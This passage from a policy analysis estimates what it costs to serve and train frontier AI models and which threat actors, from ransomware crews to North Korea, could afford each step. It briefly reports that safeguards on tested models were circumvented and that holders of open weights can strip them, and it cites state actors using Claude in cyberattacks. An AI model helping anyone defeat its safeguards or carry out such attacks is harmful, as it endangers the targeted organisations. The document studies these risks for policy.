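Newer chips are much better at this work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one GB300 equals eight H200s on Epoch's index of how many agents a chip can serve when each has 262,000 tokens of cached context. The index is a calculated estimate, and when Epoch tested it with K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Still, an actor limited to older chips would probably need several times as many to run the same number of agents.

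### One person, a busy team, and a service for millions

A single user doesn't need to rent a server if a commercial host offers the model. Hindustan Times reported in July 2026 that tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests cost an average of $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 with Moonshot's K3 and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so it set that price without competition from other hosts.

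A team that wants to keep its work private can rent the hardware. AMD's test settings let the software use 93% of each chip's memory, which leaves about 82 GB per chip after loading K3. An agent with 262,000 tokens of context would need about 3.7 GB on every chip, so the server has room for roughly 20 agents after other overheads. If the server rents for $48 an hour, each agent costs about $2.40 an hour. The server could hold more agents if the team moved idle agents' caches to cheaper memory. The team might have to run fewer if 20 working at once proved too slow, and AMD did not publish speeds.

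A thousand such agents would need 50 servers (400 chips) and cost about $21 million a year. That is only 4% of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run, but many organisations that could easily afford one server could not afford this.

A popular service needs far more hardware. Generating answers for a million people at the same moment, each at 35 tokens a second (the minimum speed in Epoch's calculation), would take 88 racks running Kimi K2.6. At $6 per chip-hour, those 6,300 chips would cost about $330 million a year, two thirds as much as Grok 4's final run. The same racks could serve many millions of users if only some were active at once, but the service would need more racks if users submitted long documents.

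Epoch AI also estimates that the world's chips could run a maximum of 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) convert projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Running without breaks, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

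The estimate is of capacity and doesn't predict how many agents people will run. Some of the memory will go to training and other uses, and delays in building data centres could leave chips idle. Hours are a poor measure of useful work. But even at the low end of the estimate, a thousand frontier agents would need only about 1/33,000 of the projected hardware. Ten million agents would need 6% to 30% of it, which very few actors could obtain, whether or not they had trained the model themselves.

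Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the number of agents all installed chips could run rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' peak computing speed rose 2.6-fold. This growth doesn't guarantee lower rents. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. If that continued, large users could outbid small ones for chips, and serving a model could become more expensive even as the hardware improved.

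### Models that think longer

Reasoning models often do better when they write more before answering, so a developer's reported score may depend on using a lot of computing for each question. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% at a low-compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Someone with the weights but little hardware would have achieved only the lower score.

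Repeated attempts have a similar effect. In tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an actor needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt could also get the actor caught.

This makes capability depend more on serving compute, but how much that matters depends on the number of tasks. Using 172 times as much computing would raise K3's average cost in Artificial Analysis's tests from $0.95 to about $163 per task. Almost anyone could pay that for one important problem, but a million problems would cost $163 million. Time can also be a limit, since a chain of 5 million tokens takes about 14 hours at 100 tokens a second. A second server can try another approach in parallel but can't make the first chain finish sooner.

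### What free software and commercial hosts provide

Open-source software handles most of the tasks involved in running an open-weight model. vLLM, a widely used serving program, comes as a ready-made package that an engineer can start on a suitable server. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's interface, so programs written for OpenAI's models need few changes. AMD published its working setup for K3 on the day Moonshot released the model's weights. The software in that setup automatically divides the model's 497,220 blocks of numbers among the eight chips.

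Serving a model can take less hardware than official recommendations suggest. Moonshot advises running K3 on 64 or more chips, according to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives a minimum of eight GB300s or comparable AMD chips and recommends several servers for production traffic. A large cluster makes each token cheaper for a service with many customers, but eight chips are enough for a small group of users.

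Operating a large service still takes skilled engineers. When many agents work for hours, the software has to send each request to a server that already holds that agent's cache, or move the cache between servers. It may also need to store caches in ordinary memory or on disk when the chips' own memory fills up. SemiAnalysis therefore calls serving agents "inherently a systems problem". An inexperienced team can get a model working in a day and still waste most of the capacity it pays for.

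Users can avoid even this work by paying a commercial host to run the model. Almost any cloud provider can offer an open-weight model, and competition pushes prices down. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model in July, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

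As with a closed model, the host can log requests and close accounts, and it might not run a version the customer has altered. An actor that wants to hide its work or remove safeguards has more reason to rent bare servers.

Making the model useful for a particular job takes more than free software or a host. An agent needs scaffolding, which is a program that gives the model tools, returns their results, saves its notes and decides when to stop. Someone has to connect the agent to files and websites, limit the damage it can do and watch for mistakes. K3 occasionally writes tool requests in a format its own software doesn't expect, so the vLLM project recommends checking each request and retrying if it is malformed. Adapting the model to a specialised field may also require further training.

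These jobs take ordinary software engineering skills, and published agent programs already handle many of them. AI coding tools can help with the rest. Building a reliable business service might take a team months, but someone who needs a task to succeed only once can tolerate many more failures. Open-weight models are therefore useful even to people without rare expertise.

### Weights without their code

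Closed weights are harder to use if an actor obtains nothing else. The file may list the name and shape of each block of numbers, from which an engineer can infer the number of layers and their sizes. But the model's code determines how those blocks fit together, which experts process each token and how text becomes tokens. An error in any of these can turn the output into nonsense, or it can make the model slightly less capable without an obvious fault, which is harder to fix.

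The engineer can test each guess about the model's design. A correct reconstruction should predict ordinary text well, and the closed model's public interface may provide answers for comparison. Testing takes much less compute than training because it needs only short passages of text. The familiar parts of the design would probably be easy to reconstruct, but a new method that the developer never described could take a skilled team much longer.

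Earlier leaks give only limited evidence. People were running Meta's first Llama models on their own computers within days of the March 2023 leak, but Meta had published the code and a paper. In January 2024 someone leaked a quantised version of an unreleased model from the French company Mistral, and existing software could run it because its design was close to Llama's. Neither leak involved a frontier model with an undisclosed design.

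K3 better illustrates what a thief might lack. It uses new methods for relating words to each other and for combining results from different layers. Anyone who downloads it gets software that already supports these methods. A thief who had similar weights but no description of the methods would have to work them out and then write fast code for them.

Custom hardware is another obstacle. Google trains its models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. The weights are just numbers, so an engineer can convert them for other chips, but the developer's fast serving code may not work on those chips. A basic version on Nvidia chips might be slow and expensive but still produce the same answers. Someone who stole the code along with the weights would avoid most of these problems.

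The missing code probably delays a capable group by weeks or months, though nobody has published a realistic test. It could stop a group with no experienced engineers. The thief still avoids the hundreds of millions of dollars that training would cost.

### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

Most people don't have a server with eight data-centre chips, but many have a gaming computer. Epoch AI compared leading models with open-weight models small enough to run on one high-end gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500. In its data, which end in August 2025, the small models matched the performance leading models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier.

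One of the models was the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Stored at 4 bits each, its 31 billion weights take about 16 GB, half the memory of an RTX 5090. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, just above the 52 that OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months before. But it scored 71% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below o1's 75%.

Epoch warns that the delay may be longer in practical use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests than large ones. Agents also make the comparison harder, because they need memory for long contexts as well as for the weights. The estimate is good evidence for short questions in 2025, but weaker evidence of when the agents of late 2026 will run on a home computer.

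The delay also applies to different, smaller models that someone has trained and published. It doesn't mean that the original frontier model will fit on a gaming card a year later. K3's weights would fill 49 RTX 5090s, and connecting that many cards would be slow and impractical. An actor with stolen frontier weights still has to run them on a proper server or distil the model into a smaller one.

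### Where serving costs are a real barrier

The table compares these uses with the $490 million estimate for Grok 4's final run. The server prices assume $6 per chip-hour.

| Use | Hardware | Cost | Share of Grok 4's final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model at home | One gaming chip | up to $2,500 to buy | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 test tasks with K3 | None, through the developer's service | $950 | 0.0002% |
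| K3 on a private server for a week | 8 chips | $8,000 | 0.002% |
| The same for a year, with about 20 agents | 8 chips | $420,000 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 K3 agents for a year | 400 chips | $21 million | 4% |
| Kimi K2.6 for a million people at once, for a year | 6,300 chips | $330 million | 67% |

Serving a model costs a trivial amount compared with training one at the frontier, whether the model is used occasionally or by a small team all year. An actor can also stop paying for serving as soon as it has what it needs, whereas an unfinished training run may be worth little. S is therefore low enough that withholding weights restricts a very large number of actors who want to do a few difficult tasks and could afford to run the model.

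Serving costs become a barrier when the value or harm comes from volume, as with thousands of agents searching for software flaws at once. They can also exceed training costs if the model was cheap to train. Running a thousand K3 agents for a year would cost nearly four times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. For such uses, obtaining the weights saves the actor a smaller share of the total cost, and access to chips still limits what it can do.

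## Which threat actors are priced out

Most organised groups can afford to run a strong model on one server. Withholding its weights therefore mainly restricts groups that could not fund training themselves, or could not turn that money into a trained model.

### The price ladder

The costs established so far form a ladder with five steps.

| What the actor pays for | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
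| Running downloaded weights | Kimi K3 on one rented server | $8,000 for a week, $420,000 for a year |
| Adapting an open model | DeepScaleR; Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run | $4,500 to $2.6 million |
| One small complete training run | DeepSeek-V3's final run; Arcee's whole budget for Trinity Large | $5.6 million to $20 million |
| A follower's programme for a year | MiniMax; Z.ai | roughly $200 million to $360 million |
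| A frontier programme for a year | OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024; all of Anthropic's expenses in 2025 | $5 billion to $10 billion |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai add staff pay, scaled to twelve months, to the R&D compute costs that Denain and Wu counted. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses were about $9.7 billion, and frontier programmes have since become much more expensive.

The cost steps are unevenly spaced. An actor that can afford Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run needs only about $3 million more for a run like DeepSeek-V3's, but a follower's programme costs at least ten times Arcee's budget. A single final training run of Grok 4's size costs an estimated $490 million, which falls between the last two steps.

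### RAND's five levels of attacker

The most widely used scale of attackers' resources comes from the research organisation RAND. To help AI developers protect their weights, RAND (2024) sorted cyber operations into five levels of "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical actors |
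|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
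| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND designed these levels for the theft of weights, not for training. Each budget covers one operation and excludes the tools and networks the attacker already has. RAND notes that an additional attack costs a state far less than building the ability to attack, because the state can reuse what it has built. A group that has never trained a model has much less to reuse.

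The budgets at the first three levels are too small for even a training run like DeepSeek-V3's. The fourth level's budget would cover that run but not the experiments before it. The fifth level's would cover Grok 4's final run twice, but only about 20% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The staff numbers are even less useful for judging who could train a frontier model, since ten experts in breaking into networks may include nobody who has trained a large model.

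### What each kind of actor has had to spend

An individual with $10,000 can rent a server to run K3 for about a week or repeat a training project the size of DeepScaleR. A small criminal crew with $1 million can run K3 for more than two years or adapt it for one purpose.

Large ransomware groups, which lock victims' computers and demand payment, take in far more. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimated that Conti extorted at least $180 million in 2021. American prosecutors say another group, LockBit, had collected at least $500 million in ransoms by 2024. However, the hackers who carried out its attacks kept about 80% of each payment, and prosecutors say the group's alleged leader received $100 million.

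Terrorist groups have occasionally been rich too. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-documented example of a terrorist group with a large technical budget. US Senate investigators put its assets at more than $1 billion, although other estimates are lower. Its chemical weapons programme cost about $30 million by a commonly cited estimate, or about 3% of the Senate figure.

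Islamic State had a higher income at its peak. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation estimated its 2014 revenue at up to $1.9 billion, much of it from taxes, oil and looting in the territory it then held. It had to use that money to pay fighters and run cities. After it lost the territory, United Nations monitors estimated its central reserves at $10 million to $25 million in early 2024.

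Total wealth is therefore a poor guide to what an actor could spend on AI. The next table shows what each actor could afford if it spent the same share, 3%, that Aum spent on chemical weapons. The North Korean figures are estimates of stolen cryptocurrency.

| Actor | Money | 3% of it | Highest step this would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti, 2021 income | $180 million | $5.4 million | Adapting an open model |
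| LockBit's alleged leader, total | $100 million | $3 million | Adapting an open model |
| Islamic State, 2014 income | up to $1.9 billion | $57 million | One small complete run |
| Islamic State, 2024 reserves | $10–25 million | $0.3–0.8 million | A modest adaptation |
| North Korea, 2025 thefts | $2 billion | $60 million | One small complete run |
| North Korea, 2026 thefts | $7.4 billion | $220 million | A follower's year, barely |

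The 3% is only an illustration. A group that badly wanted its own model could spend a larger share, but most groups would spend nothing because they can download a model.

Published AI budgets are a better guide than national wealth to what middle-sized states are willing to spend. India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI programme in 2024, and Canada announced about $1.4 billion over five years for computing. Each comes to between $250 million and $280 million a year, about the cost of a follower's programme. Neither country is an obvious threat, and both governments divide the money among many companies and researchers, but a hostile state of similar size could concentrate its spending on one model.

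The United States and China can pay for a frontier programme, and both are home to companies that already run one or come close.

### What money does not buy

Chips are the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A group can rent eight chips from almost anyone, but if it wants tens of thousands of connected chips, it has few possible suppliers, most of which are subject to American law.

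Criminals also have to keep a long project secret. Police can seize their hardware, as forces from several countries did with LockBit's servers in February 2024. A group that loses a rented server can copy its model to another, but a group that loses a training cluster halfway through a run may lose months of work along with the hardware.

Recruitment makes secrecy harder. The ransomware group Conti had dozens of salaried staff, and in 2022, after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone published tens of thousands of its internal messages. The group closed down within months. A team training a frontier model would need people with rarer skills than Conti's staff had, and most of those people could earn a very good living legally.

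Time is also a barrier for short-lived groups. Even with money and chips, a newcomer has to build a team, experiment, and then train the model for weeks or months. A state can wait that long, but a ransomware group might break up before it has a finished model.

Keeping training methods secret may be a weaker barrier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who judged that even the least capable attackers could use some routes to a developer's methods, such as exposed passwords and former employees. A useful idea can leak in a short conversation, while stealing weights means copying a very large file. But a group that knows the idea still needs chips and practice in running a large cluster.

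### North Korea

North Korea has more money than any criminal group in the table, but it has more trouble spending it than most states do. Its hackers stole a record $2 billion in digital assets in 2025, including $1.46 billion in one theft, according to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026). The latest estimate, from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, is that they stole $7.4 billion in 2026 up to 30 October. TRM Labs sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools, and its figures are not official.

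This income is very irregular. It totaled only about $643 million in the first half of 2026, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). A single theft of $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October makes up 86% of the year's total. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking campaign. North Korea denied it, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026), and Donald Trump said "we don't know if it's North Korea", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026).

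If the FBI is right, North Korea still can't spend all of the stolen money. TRM Labs says nearly $2.7 billion was frozen and the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. They have to launder those assets before they can buy much with them. American agencies say stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funds for the country's weapons programmes, so AI spending would compete with those programmes for the money.

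RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A follower's programme would cost between a quarter and nine tenths of that, so North Korea could afford one, but only as one of its main cyber projects.

Getting the chips would be harder. A 2017 United Nations resolution forbids all countries from selling computers and other electronics to North Korea, so North Korea would have to smuggle the chips or rent them abroad through a front company. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, allegedly to China and elsewhere. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If North Korea obtained that many H100s and used them well, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about three weeks, but repeating Grok 4's at 40% utilisation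 would take seven and a half years.

North Korea has people with relevant skills. It places programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and its scientists have published research on machine learning. But no large North Korean training run is publicly known, and the country can't openly hire engineers with frontier experience. It could probably complete a run like DeepSeek-V3's if its leaders prioritized it, but a run near the frontier looks out of reach for now.

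North Korea has little reason to train its own frontier model. Running K3, an open model, on a rented server for a year would cost about 0.02% of what the country stole in 2025. If its hackers needed a capability that no open model has, breaking into a developer's network would be a more natural choice than training a model.

### Three budgets, one withheld model

Suppose a company withholds a model that cost $500 million to train and requires a server like K3's, at $420,000 a year, to run. Withholding the model restricts actors that can afford the server but not the training.

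A crew with $1 million is in the restricted group. If costs fall at the rates estimated earlier, it would have to wait two to six years to afford the training, and roughly two to five months longer if it also set aside enough money to serve the model for a year.

An equivalent open-weight model has usually appeared within ten months, even when measured by private tests, so another developer's release ends the restriction early. If every developer near the frontier withheld its weights, the crew would have to wait the full two to six years.

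An organization with $30 million, about what Aum spent on chemical weapons, is also in the restricted group. It would have to wait eleven months to three and a half years, depending on how fast costs fall and whether it must repeat the original developer's experiments. The shortest wait is about as long as the longest lag for open models. But these estimates exclude the time needed to find engineers and chips, so waiting for a published model would almost certainly still be quicker.

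North Korea is harder to classify. The $2.4 billion would cover the $500 million run, so if North Korea only had to pay for that, it would be outside the restricted group. If it also had to repeat all the experiments, the bill at OpenAI's 2024 ratio would be $5 billion, which would put it inside. The shortage of chips probably puts it inside either way, because an actor that can't buy the hardware can't train a model, however much money it has. For such actors, T(t) has to include the cost and delay of getting round sanctions, which outsiders can't estimate well.

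### Whether dangerous uses need a frontier model

Withholding a new model doesn't prevent misuse for which an old one is good enough, and this covers a lot of misuse. Fraudsters, for example, don't need a frontier model to write convincing emails, because anyone can already download a model that writes them well.

The argument is much less convincing for difficult cyberattacks, where Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models in the government tests described earlier. An attacker with only open models would therefore have been considerably less capable than one with access to those American models, at least until the next release.

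Officials use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. The US government's main assessment of this risk dates from July 2024, when the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting those then available. NTIA found "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" to justify restrictions, but recommended keeping the option of restricting future models.

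That was a judgement about the evidence, not a finding that open weights were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reports that the agency also said it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models. The strongest open model at the time was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released a week earlier. NTIA's conclusion therefore can't settle whether someone should publish a model from late 2026.

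The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by international experts for governments, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is much weaker than showing that the models do help. Aum also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having ample money and trained scientists. Expert advice from a model might have corrected some of its mistakes, but Aum would still have had to do the laboratory work.

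### Paid interfaces as a substitute

Withholding a model's weights doesn't prevent serious misuse, because a group that can't get them may still be able to pay for access or use a stolen or fraudulent account. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. In November it said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, that the model had done 80–90% of the work, and that a few of the intrusions had succeeded. These are Anthropic's own accounts, but the company had little to gain by inventing them.

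In the November case, however, Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Nobody could have done that if the group had run the model on its own server. The International AI Safety Report likewise notes that users can more easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models and can run them where nobody is monitoring.

How much an interface restricts an attacker depends on the quality of its safeguards. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute said it had found a way round the safeguards of every model it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Seven hours of work won't stop a capable group, though it may stop an impatient one. The developer can also repair the flaw afterwards, whereas someone who holds the weights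 has to remove the safeguards only once.

Someone who uses a model through an interface may also lose access in the middle of an operation. Even so, withholding the weights mainly restricts uses that a provider would detect or refuse, which are fewer than the training price alone suggests.

### States that can train their own

EleutherAI's argument depended on the guess that a few very capable actors cause nearly all the harm. If those actors are states with their own frontier developers, withholding model weights mostly burdens everyone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported part of this view in January 2024, when it judged that highly capable states were the best placed to use AI in advanced cyber operations.

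The same assessment expected less skilled criminals to benefit too, from a lower starting point. The International AI Safety Report finds that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are using AI in their operations. The American and Chinese governments are not priced out, but they are only two actors. Aum, Islamic State, the ransomware groups and probably North Korea could not have trained a frontier model, and each has done serious damage without one.

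These groups also respond differently to threats than major powers do. A government that uses AI to attack another country risks retaliation against its territory and trade. A cult that expects the end of the world has much less to lose, and police may not know it exists until it acts. The number of actors able to cause great harm can therefore matter even when the strongest already have that capability.

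The objection that theft avoids the cost of training is strongest for states that can't train frontier models but are good at stealing. RAND judges that a leading cyber power can mount more than 100 operations a year, each with the equivalent of 100 people and $10 million, so the barrier for such a state is the developer's security.
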